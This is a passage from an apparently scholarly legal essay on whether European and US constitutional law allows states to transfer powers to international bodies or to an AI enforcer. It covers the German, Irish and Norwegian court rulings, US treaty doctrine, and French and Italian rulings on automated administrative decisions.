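| Poland, Article 90 | "an international organization or international institution" | Two-thirds in each house, with half the members present, or a referendum |

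If every member votes, 43 of the 169 members of Norway's parliament, the Storting, can block a transfer, as can 154 of the 460 members of Poland's lower house. In Denmark, 30 of the 179 members of parliament can block one, but the government can then call a referendum. The proposal passes that referendum unless a majority votes against it and the "no" votes amount to at least 30 per cent of the electorate.

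Denmark, Norway and Poland also limit how much parliament may hand over. Poland can delegate powers only "in relation to certain matters", and Norway only "within objectively defined fields". In 1998, Denmark's Supreme Court concluded from similar wording that an international body may not decide the extent of its own powers.

### Could software be an "authority"?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a computer program could receive state powers under such a clause. A program by itself almost certainly could not. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations define an international organisation as one that is founded on a treaty or similar instrument and has its own legal personality. A program has neither, and Norway could not "belong" to it.

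Governments could instead found an organisation by treaty and make the software its only decision-maker. That might satisfy the wording of the constitutions, especially Germany's. The German word translated as "organisations", *Einrichtungen*, is broader than the English and can also mean facilities. The German court has also taken a broad view of who can act for an organisation. In a 1984 case about American nuclear missiles stationed in West Germany, it treated the US president, who would decide whether to fire them, as acting for NATO.

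Judges who looked past the wording would probably be harder to satisfy. The members of an ordinary organisation appoint its officials, pay for it and can correct it by amending its treaty. If they could do none of this, they would be members in name only. The German court also expects an organisation that receives sovereign powers to offer people adequate legal protection against its decisions. The founders would therefore need to add a tribunal that could overrule the software, so the software's decisions would no longer be final.

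Governments could also try to avoid the clauses by denying that they had transferred any powers. *Treaty-Following AI* treats an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, and governments might likewise describe a shared enforcer as a tool that each of them uses on its own territory. They would then not need a special majority. But a government can hardly claim as its own a tool that it cannot switch off, and it would still have to satisfy the rules that courts apply to automated decisions by a state's own officials.

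### The Lisbon judgment of 2009

The Treaty of Lisbon, which the EU's governments signed in 2007, widened the EU's powers and extended majority voting. Members of the Bundestag, Germany's directly elected chamber, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop ratification. The court upheld the treaty on 30 June 2009 but set limits on this and every later transfer of powers (Federal Constitutional Court, 2009).

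The court reasoned that the right to vote for the Bundestag means little if the Bundestag has nothing important left to decide. Any voter may therefore challenge a treaty for leaving it too little power. The Basic Law also forbids amending the principle of democracy, so even a two-thirds vote in both houses cannot make Germany a province of a European state. The people would first have to adopt a new constitution.

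The EU may have only the powers its members have conferred on it, and Germany may not give it the power to extend them. German lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide on one's own competences. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also ruled out blanket authorizations whose later use nobody could foresee.

Under one provision of the Lisbon Treaty, the heads of government could unanimously agree to replace unanimity with majority voting in a whole area of policy. The change would go ahead unless a national parliament objected within six months. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the Bundestag's silence could not count as consent. The chancellor could agree to such a change only after both houses of the German parliament had passed a law approving it.

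The judges said that the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, must keep control of how a treaty develops after they approve it. They called this duty responsibility for integration. According to the German Bundestag's *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009), the court found the act approving the treaty constitutional but objected to the accompanying act on the two houses' rights. It found that German law gave them too little say. Parliament passed a new version of that act in September, and Germany ratified the treaty.

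The court also named subjects in which a democracy must keep substantial room to decide for itself, including criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, and schools. It was strictest about sending soldiers into armed operations abroad. Since 1994 it had required the Bundestag's consent for these deployments, and it now held that European integration could not remove that requirement. If the EU's governments proposed a mission that bypassed the Bundestag, Germany's representative would have to vote against it.

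Germany's freedom to leave also mattered to the court, which described membership as a "reversible self-commitment" and held that neither the other members nor the EU's institutions could prevent withdrawal. The judges reserved the power to check whether EU acts exceed the EU's conferred powers or damage the core of the Basic Law, because they saw no other way to protect the basic structures of sovereign member states.

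### Payments that start by themselves

The euro crisis tested what the court had said about spending in its Lisbon judgment. In 2010 the Bundestag authorized guarantees for loans to Greece and for a temporary rescue fund, which together could have cost Germany about €170 billion, more than half of a year's federal budget. The court upheld them on 7 September 2011 because it would intervene only if parliament had plainly gone too far, and later parliaments could still have made a budget even after a total loss.

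But the court ruled that, in future, the Bundestag may not agree to an automatic guarantee or payment mechanism that has no strict conditions, has no limit on its effects and, once started, is beyond the Bundestag's control and influence. Nor may it accept permanent arrangements that amount to liability for other states' free decisions. It must approve each large measure of aid individually. The court also tightened the German law on the temporary fund, which had required the government only to try to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee. After the ruling, the government normally needed the committee's consent in advance.

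The permanent fund that followed, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), relied on automatic payments. If the fund was about to default, its managing director could call in capital, and members had to pay within seven days. If some members failed to pay, the fund would ask the others for more. Germany held 27.15 per cent of the capital, so it would owe €2.71 billion of a €10 billion call. If members holding a tenth of the capital did not pay, Germany would owe €3.02 billion.

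Critics feared that such increases could exceed Germany's agreed maximum. On 12 September 2012 the court let ratification proceed on two conditions. Germany's liability had to stay below about €190 billion unless its representative agreed to more, and the ESM's secrecy rules could not be used to withhold information from the Bundestag. The ESM's members issued a declaration confirming both points. German law also requires the country's representative to reject any new aid that the Bundestag has not approved, and Germany's 27 per cent share is enough to block it.

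The judges therefore accepted a payment that nobody in Berlin could stop once it was due, because parliament had capped it and would vote on the loans that might make it necessary. A capped penalty should fare better under this rule than an open-ended one. However, the court was protecting the budget and has not said that the same test applies to non-financial penalties.

### Two rulings in 2020

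In March 2017 the roughly 35 members of the Bundestag present voted unanimously to join the Unified Patent Court, a new court for disputes over European patents. A lawyer challenged the vote, arguing that the agreement needed two-thirds of the whole house. In a decision published in March 2020, the Constitutional Court agreed by five votes to three and declared the approval void. The five judges held that moving disputes from German judges to an international court changed the substance of the Basic Law, and that voters are entitled to expect parliament to do this only with the required two-thirds. The Bundestag voted again that November, with well over two-thirds in favour, and the patent court opened in 2023. Denmark had held a referendum on the same agreement in 2014 because it lacked the required five-sixths majority in parliament.

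The second ruling caused a much larger quarrel. Since 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of government and other public bonds to raise inflation. The EU treaties allow the ECB to make monetary policy but leave most economic policy to member states. The EU's Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018. On 5 May 2020 seven of the eight German judges held that the EU court had examined the programme so superficially that its ruling did not bind Germany. They thought the ECB had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the effects on savers, house prices and weak companies. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed these effects.

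The Bundesbank never had to stop buying bonds. The ECB would not answer to a national court, but it let the Bundesbank give the government and the Bundestag documents about the ECB's deliberations. On 2 July 2020 the Bundestag declared that these documents met the Constitutional Court's demands. The plaintiffs disagreed and asked the court to enforce its judgment, but it refused in 2021.

That June the European Commission began proceedings against Germany for breaking EU law. It closed them in December, after the German government had formally recognized the primacy of EU law and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid a repetition. It is hard to see what the government could do, since it cannot instruct the judges. The conflict shows how reluctant German institutions were to stop an outside body, even after the court had told them they had the power to do so.

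### Ireland before 2022

Ireland's constitution leaves treaty-making to the government. A treaty that costs public money also needs the approval of the Dáil, the lower house, and no treaty becomes part of Irish law unless the Oireachtas, the whole parliament, legislates for it. The laws of the European Communities would apply in Ireland directly, which the constitution did not provide for, so voters amended it in 1972. They later approved separate amendments for new EU treaties and for the International Criminal Court.

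In *Crotty* (1987), the Irish Supreme Court required a referendum on a treaty on foreign policy cooperation because it would restrict the government in a field that the constitution assigned to it. In *Pringle* (2012), the court let Ireland join the ESM rescue fund without a referendum. Doyle (2023) explains the difference in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty*. Any treaty restricts what a state may do later, but the constitution forbids the transfer of the power to make policy. The Irish judges were therefore much less worried about the rescue fund than the German judges had been.

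### *Costello*: awards that judges could hardly refuse

CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, covers some matters that belong to the EU and others that belong to its member states, so each member state has to ratify it. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017. The part not yet applied would set up tribunals where a Canadian investor could claim damages from an EU country whose laws or decisions broke the protections CETA gives investors. The tribunals could not strike down a law, and they would have to treat national law as a fact and follow the national courts' interpretation of it, but their awards can be large. The Swedish company Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion under a different treaty over Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power, and settled for €1.4 billion.

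Patrick Costello, a Green member of the Dáil whose party was in government, sued to stop the government from ratifying on a Dáil vote alone. He lost in the High Court. On 11 November 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for him by four votes to three, and all seven judges wrote separate judgments.

Gerard Hogan (2022), one of the majority in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, explains why the court had to decide before any investor had brought a claim. He notes that the Irish constitution shields whatever EU membership makes necessary. Ireland was still free to refuse CETA, but once every country had ratified it, the agreement would become an obligation of membership and no Irish court could review it again.

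The majority objected to how Irish courts would have to enforce awards. An investor could bring a claim under the rules of the Washington Convention, a 1965 treaty on investment disputes. Ireland's Arbitration Act of 2010 makes an award under that convention enforceable in the same way as a High Court judgment. The High Court would have to enforce the award except in unusual circumstances, such as forgery. People who were not judges, and whom no Irish institution had appointed, could thus give orders that Irish courts would carry out. They could even award damages because of an Irish Supreme Court decision, although the constitution makes that court's decisions final.

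The European Court of Human Rights also rules against Ireland, but its judgments bind the state only in international law. Elizabeth Dunne's lead judgment on CETA held that near-automatic enforcement "takes a CETA award back from the international plane to the domestic legal system" (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Supreme Court Blocks Ireland Ratifying CETA*, 2023). Hogan compared the Arbitration Act to "a sort of makeshift pontoon bridge" that carried awards into the domestic legal system.

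Hogan had two further objections, which most of his colleagues rejected. He thought that the Oireachtas would legislate less freely if the state had to pay damages for laws passed in good faith. He also objected to a joint committee of the EU and Canada that could issue interpretations binding on the tribunals. Governments had included this power so that they could correct tribunals that misread the agreement. WTO members have had a similar power on paper but have never used it. Hogan considered this lawmaking, because the committee could in effect amend the treaty without Ireland's consent or a vote in the Dáil. His second objection is a good one, because a shared power to overrule a tribunal does little for a small country that other governments may outvote or ignore.

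### The dissent and the cure

Chief Justice Donal O'Donnell, who dissented, thought that the tribunals and the Irish courts would answer different questions. He reasoned that Irish judgments would remain final in Irish law even if someone brought a claim in international law about the same facts. He also found that CETA would not in practice prevent Irish institutions from doing their work, because only Canadian investors could claim, the remedies were limited, and a measure bad enough to break CETA's rules would normally be invalid in Irish law anyway. He and Ann Power, another dissenter, thought that how easily investors could enforce the awards did not affect whether the tribunals intruded on the courts.

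The judges were much closer on the solution. Hogan proposed that the Oireachtas give the High Court an express power to refuse to enforce an award that seriously compromised Ireland's constitutional identity, its fundamental constitutional principles, or its duty to uphold EU law. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (2022) shows that six of the seven judges supported this.

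| Judges | Could Ireland ratify under the law as it stood? | Would a power to refuse awards make ratification lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Dunne, Baker, Hogan | No | Yes |
| Charleton | No | No |
| O'Donnell, MacMenamin, Power | Yes | Yes, though it was unnecessary |

Peter Charleton thought that such a power would itself breach CETA and would not give the Irish courts back what they had lost. The deeper problem for Doyle is that no single reason for finding ratification unconstitutional had four votes. Three of the majority were worried only about awards that offended Ireland's constitutional identity, and one was worried about awards in general. The judges did not explain what an offending award would look like, and the few descriptions of constitutional identity in the case are almost as broad as the constitution. Doyle adds that an investor would need to go to the High Court only if Ireland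 had already broken its promise to Canada and the other parties by refusing to pay.

This last argument is less persuasive than the others. Governments do sometimes refuse to pay, and the judges had to decide what Irish courts should do if a government had a good reason to refuse. But Hogan's remedy would protect only assets in Ireland. The state would still owe the money under the treaty, and the investor could try to seize Irish commercial property in another country that had joined the Washington Convention, as Michael Campbell's lawyers did with Zimbabwean property in South Africa.

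Hogan also had to show that the convention permitted the statute he proposed, because the convention allows national courts almost no grounds for refusing to enforce an award. He relied on a 2020 case in which the UK Supreme Court called it "arguable" that a national court could apply the same defences to an award as to its own final judgments, which is thin support for a statute on which ratification would depend.

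### What the Oireachtas has done since

The Irish government took three years to bring in the legislation. Its Arbitration (Amendment) Bill reached its main debate in the Dáil on 9 December 2025, after a committee agreed to skip the usual scrutiny of the draft (Irish Legal News' *CETA bill to be expedited through Oireachtas*). President Catherine Connolly signed it in June 2026. The law also clears the way for similar agreements with Chile, Mexico, Singapore and Vietnam, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026).

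The Bill followed Hogan's proposal closely. As Mondaq's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025 Supports International Investment* describes it, an investor needs the High Court's leave to enforce an award, and the award cannot be enforced if doing so would compromise Ireland's constitutional order or the autonomy of EU law. The only appeal is to the Supreme Court, if it agrees to hear one. A minister can extend the procedure to further agreements by an order that stands unless either house annuls it within 21 days. The German court had refused to accept parliamentary silence as consent to a change in the treaties. The Irish order, however, concerns only how Irish courts treat awards, and ratifying a costly treaty still takes a vote in the Dáil.

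Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, sued within days of the signature (The Irish Times, *Sinn Féin MEP sues Government over EU-Canada trade deal law*, 2026). She and her assistant, Sárán Fogarty, want an injunction against ratification. The government told the court that it would give one day's notice before ratifying (The Irish Times, *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan’s Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard*, 2026). The High Court began hearing the case on 27 October (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade*, 2026). If the state wins and ratifies, the constitution's protection for obligations of EU membership may eventually prevent any later challenge to the agreement.

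### Norway: a small transfer by simple majority

Norway is outside the EU but applies many of its market rules through the European Economic Area. In 2018 its parliament, the Storting, agreed by a simple majority to adopt a package of EU energy laws. Within the EU, the agency ACER can settle some disputes between national energy regulators. For Norway, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors the non-EU countries in the area, has these powers. It addresses its decisions to Norway's energy regulator, which has to carry them out.

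The campaign group No to the EU argued that the Storting had needed the three-quarters majority in Article 115 of Norway's constitution. It first had to establish that a court could hear the case. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts may in principle review the Storting's consent to treaties, and by twelve votes to five that this action could proceed (Supreme Court of Norway's *No to the EU may bring an action against the State*).

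The campaigners lost on the merits on 31 October 2023. Alongside Article 115, Norwegian practice has long allowed the Storting to transfer powers by a simple majority if the transfer is "of limited significance", as the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023) describes it. According to the law firm Hjort, No to the EU had argued that the agency's decisions could indirectly affect Norwegian electricity prices. But the court found that the transfer interfered little with Norway's own authority, so a simple majority was enough. If every member votes, a simple majority is 85 votes, while Article 115 requires 127.

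Irish judges treated the CETA tribunals as a question of principle, and Hogan said the answer could only be yes or no, however rarely investors might sue. Norwegian judges asked how much authority Norway had transferred. The Norwegian approach suits small technical bodies, because otherwise each transfer to them would need a supermajority or a referendum. It works less well against a long series of small transfers. Unless judges are willing to add them up, each could pass by a simple majority even if all of them together would have needed three-quarters.

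## The United States: Senate conditions and limits on delegating power abroad

The US Constitution has no transfer clause. It sets out how the country makes treaties, but not how much power a treaty may give to an outside body. The Supreme Court has never struck down a treaty for giving away too much power. The limits come from rulings on related questions and from terms that Congress has attached to particular agreements.

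### Three routes to a binding agreement

The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) explains, but the United States can also bind itself by executive agreement. Some of these agreements rest on an act of Congress and others on the president's own authority.

| Route | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 |
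| Act of Congress | A majority in each house | WTO agreements, 1994 |
| President alone | Nobody else | Claims settlement with Iran, 1981 |

All three bind the country equally under international law. The Constitution sets out a procedure only for the first, and scholars have long argued about whether an act of Congress can always replace it. Courts have avoided the question. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) should have gone to the Senate as a treaty.

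The president's own authority is the narrowest basis for delegating power abroad, yet it has supported one of the largest grants of power to outside judges. To free American hostages in 1981, the United States agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a tribunal in The Hague with three American members, three Iranian members and three from other countries. Congress never voted on the agreement, which ended companies' lawsuits, but the Supreme Court upheld it that year, mainly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements.

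### When a treaty is law in an American court

Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning judges apply them without further legislation, while others are promises that Congress must carry out by statute. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican on death row for murder. Texas police had not told him he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, and Texas refused.

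The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, and Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the political branches. The Charter's remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that if ICJ judgments automatically bound American judges, the country would lose the option of not complying, which the veto was meant to protect. The Court also held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August.

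Congress can still make outside judgments enforceable after the ruling. A 1966 statute already requires federal courts to enforce investment awards under the Washington Convention like the final judgment of a state court, and Roberts cited it as an example. Ireland's Supreme Court found a very similar law to be an obstacle to ratifying CETA.

### Promises that a later Congress can undo

The Supreme Court's 1888 rule that a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty in domestic law still holds. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, from the American Society of International Law, explains that judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress meant to break a treaty, so they try hard to read the two texts as compatible. When they cannot, they typically let the later statute prevail, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

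Congress has used this power knowingly. In 1971 it allowed chrome imports from Rhodesia to resume, although the country's white-minority government was under UN sanctions that the United States had voted for. A federal appeals court acknowledged that this breached the UN Charter but held that Congress had the power to do it.

The Constitution ranks above both statutes and treaties. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned two women whom military courts had convicted of killing their husbands, American servicemen in Britain and Japan. Agreements with both countries had let the United States hold such trials. The Supreme Court had upheld the convictions a year earlier, but it reversed itself and ruled that civilians facing the death penalty were entitled to a jury. Justice Hugo Black wrote, for four justices, that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or any other branch from the Constitution's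 restraints.

A later Congress could forbid officials to carry out a treaty even if the Senate had approved it unanimously and its terms let no party ever leave. This would take an ordinary majority and the president's signature, and American courts would apply the new law. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own, as Jimmy Carter did from the defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but any later Congress can repeal that bar. Only a constitutional amendment would bind later governments, and that needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and 38 states.

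### Decisions that treaty parties make later

A treaty can also delegate power by letting its parties fill in the details after ratification. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop making and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. For 2005, the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for these uses. It could make or import 7,659 tonnes and had to take the other 1,283 from stocks.

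The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks appeared to be at least that large. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the parties had said that exemptions should take stocks into account, and because the Clean Air Act allows exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol.

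In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Council. Judge Raymond Randolph called the decisions of the treaty's parties political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and reasoned that nobody would think the agreement had changed American law. If the parties' decisions were law, he argued, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or have let treaties change without the Senate. The court read the statute so as to avoid deciding whether that would be unconstitutional.

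Randolph's analogy is weaker than it looks because no statute mentions the treaty in his example, whereas Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the Protocol. The Protocol permits only what the parties decide to permit, so if their decisions had no legal force, it is hard to see what allowed the EPA to exempt anyone. Congress had even defined the Protocol to include "adjustments" that the parties adopt without ratification. But it was more cautious about methyl bromide and told the EPA to be no stricter than the schedule in effect on 21 October 1998.

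Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties had only filled a gap in the Protocol, not interpreted it, and that the case did not decide whether American courts must follow a tribunal whose judgments the country has promised to accept. A decision by a treaty's parties can bind the United States towards other governments while giving nobody a claim in an American court. Such decisions therefore need not be "really only political commitments", a possibility raised in the title of a post about *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

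Scholars had already divided over the constitutional question that Randolph avoided. In 2000, Julian Ku defined an international delegation as a transfer of "constitutionally-assigned federal powers" (quoted in Bradley and Kelley) and saw it as a threat to the separation of powers. In 2003, Curtis Bradley worried that voters could not hold foreign decision-makers to account. He suggested presuming that their decisions have no domestic force until Congress acts, and Ku has favoured a similar rule. Edward Swaine replied in 2004 that giving some power to outsiders disperses it, which is much of the purpose of the separation of powers. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the Harvard Law Review, treats these grants like any other delegation by Congress and argues that an agreement may need such a grant just to be enforced or interpreted.

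Bradley's presumption is a mild constraint because Congress can overcome it by legislating. *Medellín* came close to adopting it. Swaine's argument matters more once Congress has legislated, because the courts must then decide whether the Constitution allows the delegation.

### Private parties and officers of the United States

The closest precedents concern power that Congress gave to private parties at home. A 1935 law let the larger coal producers and the miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", since the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would regulate. Four years later, the Court upheld a replacement law under which coal companies only proposed minimum prices and a federal agency decided on them.

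The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies a percentage of their expected quarterly revenue to subsidize services in poor and rural areas. The rate was 25.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2022. A private non-profit company prepares the estimates behind the rate, which counts as approved unless the FCC acts within 14 days of publishing it.

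The challengers objected that the FCC approved the company's estimates by silence and merely rubber-stamped them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a six-justice majority, answered that the FCC reviews the estimates before it publishes anything. She thought it irrelevant how often the FCC changed them, because the company's figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so". The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget.

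No Supreme Court ruling applies this doctrine to a body that governments have set up by treaty. The members of such a body are not private parties, though their interests may well be adverse to those of Americans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined Kagan's opinion, noted separately that limits on delegation are weaker in foreign affairs. The Court that decided *Carter Coal* also let Congress leave it to President Roosevelt whether to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay. But Kavanaugh's reason was that the president has his own constitutional powers in foreign affairs, which does not justify delegating power to foreign officials, who have no such powers.

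The Appointments Clause may be a larger obstacle. It sets out how the president, the courts and heads of departments appoint officers of the United States, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that anyone exercising "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer. Trade panels under NAFTA and its successor may conflict with this rule. When Canada or a Canadian company disputes American anti-dumping duties, five panellists, many of them trade lawyers, can review the duties in place of an American court. The two governments choose the panellists, and American agencies must follow their decisions.

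American producers challenged these panels twice. One case failed in 1997 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and another ended after the two governments settled their dispute over Canadian lumber in 2006. The Justice Department had concluded in 1995 that arbitrators are not officers, so the Appointments Clause does not prevent binding arbitration. Congress also provided that if a court strikes down the agencies' duty to obey the panels, the president may accept a panel's decision on behalf of the United States. Under Kagan's reasoning, this arrangement should be constitutional even if the president accepts every decision.

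### What the Senate demanded on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from an international organization in The Hague enter factories and military sites. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The organization's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only within twelve hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, and the two states concerned cannot vote. To protect these inspections, the designers required a vote to stop one rather than to approve one.

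The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its text, so the Senate instead attached conditions that bind the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, negotiators drew up 33 conditions and the White House accepted 28. The Senate struck out the other five, one of which would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify first. On 24 April 1997 the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26. It also objected to treaties that rule out reservations, citing Lodge's view that Senate changes to a treaty are a further stage of its negotiation (U.S. Senate, 1997).

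Several conditions protect the Senate's role. An American must attend every conference on amending the convention and vote on every amendment, because an amendment passes if a majority supports it and no state votes against it, and it can then bind states that stayed away or abstained. The president must send any amendment to the Senate as a treaty. The Senate also declared that it would consider agreements making militarily significant cuts in American forces only as treaties, although Congress had approved a 1972 limit on American and Soviet missiles by joint resolution.

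Other conditions capped U.S. payments towards the organization's costs at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress agreed to more, and barred samples that inspectors collected in the United States from going to foreign laboratories. If an owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. President Clinton promised in The White House's *To the Senate of the United States* (1997) to carry out all 28 conditions "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities".

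Congress added further provisions in the implementing act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The act makes it unlawful to wilfully obstruct an inspection it authorizes. However, the president may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. He may also object to individual inspectors, and no court can review his objection. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons.

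The warrant requirement is compatible with the convention, which lets a state take account of its constitutional law on searches in challenge inspections. The refusal power conflicts with the convention, because states have no right to turn away a challenge inspection. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized Congress for the refusal power while the bill was still pending. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) reported that the convention's supporters feared other countries would copy the refusal power. Its practical effect is hard to judge, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

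### Soldiers for the United Nations

The UN Charter of 1945 expected members to make troops available to the Security Council through special agreements. The UN Participation Act, passed that December, lets the president negotiate such an agreement but requires Congress to approve it. The president can then supply the agreed forces without asking Congress again, but the act gives him no authority to send more. This let Congress decide in advance how many troops the Council could have, whereas Lodge had wanted a vote on each case.

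No country has concluded an agreement to make forces available to the UN Security Council under Article 43 of the Charter. When the Council called for help for South Korea in 1950, President Truman sent American forces without asking Congress, relying on his powers as commander-in-chief. The UN Participation Act gave the president much more freedom over economic sanctions, letting him impose them by order whenever the Council called for them. Congress took back part of that power with a statute allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome despite UN sanctions.

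### Limits that Congress could lift

Few of these limits come from the Constitution. A treaty cannot stop a later Congress from passing laws that conflict with it or authorize trials that the Bill of Rights forbids, and Congress must approve any money the treaty requires. An American official must probably also be able to reject an outside body's decision before it becomes U.S. law. The trade panels make this less certain, because Congress told federal agencies to obey them and no court has decided whether Congress had the power to do so.

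Congress chose most of the other limits. It could pass an ordinary statute to repeal the ban on exporting samples and the power to refuse inspections. It could also make ICJ judgments enforceable in American courts, at least where they respect the Bill of Rights. The Constitution therefore leaves room for much stronger outside enforcement than the United States has accepted.

Political limits can still be as hard to remove as constitutional ones, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed with seven votes to spare, so any eight of its supporters could have defeated it by insisting on one more condition.

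## Courts on software that officials cannot overrule

If a government tried to avoid a transfer clause by calling an AI enforcer a tool of its own officials, it would have to meet the standards that its domestic courts set for automated decisions. French and Italian judges accept such decisions if a public body can explain them and people can get them changed. Albania's constitutional court avoided ruling on whether an AI "minister" was lawful, and an American court found that sanctions law did not apply to software that nobody controls.

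### France: mastery of the algorithm

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators referred it to the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect. The senators argued that officials would stop judging each person's circumstances. They worried most about software that rewrites its own rules as it learns, because an authority using such software would not know which rule it had applied to anyone, and nobody could publish the rules in advance. They also thought the state would be handing machines the power to make regulations, which the constitution gives to the prime minister.

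The Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the judges read the law as letting an authority apply only rules and criteria that it had defined beforehand, so it gave up no rule-making power. They also relied on three conditions for using an algorithm alone:

1. The authority tells people that an algorithm decided their case and, if they ask, explains its main features.
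2. People can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying on the algorithm alone, and they can also go to court.
3. The algorithm does not process sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The Council added a requirement of *maîtrise*, or mastery. The authority must understand and control the system, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to people in detail and in intelligible form how the system handled their case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority could still use a system that changed every week if it checked and approved each change. A large neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, but it may still fail the wider requirement because its operators often cannot explain a single result in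 detail.

The most awkward part of the ruling for arms control is its rule on secret algorithms. An authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a protected secret, and French law protects defence and foreign policy secrets. The designers of an AI enforcer would probably want to hide some of its detection methods, since a state that knew them could evade them. Under the French rule, an official would then have to take part in the decision.

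### Italy: the teachers who could not see the rule

After a 2015 reform, Italy's education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Nicotra and Varone (2019) trace the first major Italian ruling on algorithms to this procedure. Some teachers were sent far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted, and the ministry had not disclosed how the software assigned places.

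In an invented example, Anna has 80 points, Bruno has 60, and both want to work in Bari. The software fills posts in two rounds. In the first, Bari has no vacancies, so the software sends Anna to Milan. In the second, Bari has one, and Bruno gets it. Nothing has malfunctioned, but unless Anna knows about the rounds, she cannot tell whether the cause was a programming error, a bad rule or a lawful one, and she has nothing specific to challenge.

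The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers on 8 April 2019. It approved of using software for large, routine procedures but treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form. Desantis (2019) explains in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* that people must therefore be able to know the rule in the algorithm. Judges must also be able to review it, so the ministry has to translate the code into terms that lawyers can argue about.

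In the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the ministry was appealing against teachers who had won in a lower court. It lost, and the judges set out three principles, which AteneoWeb summarizes:

- **Knowability:** people have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity:** a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people should not rest on an automated process alone.
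- **Non-discrimination:** whoever runs the system should use suitable mathematical and statistical methods to prevent discriminatory results.

Under the principle of non-exclusivity, someone in the process must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated result. The judges also refused to let software companies treat the software's rule as a trade secret, and required the public body with legal power over the decision to answer for it.

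The contents of Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* indicate that earlier Italian cases considered whether an algorithm was only an instrument and whether it could make discretionary choices. In December 2019 the Council of State saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, provided that a person could reject the result.

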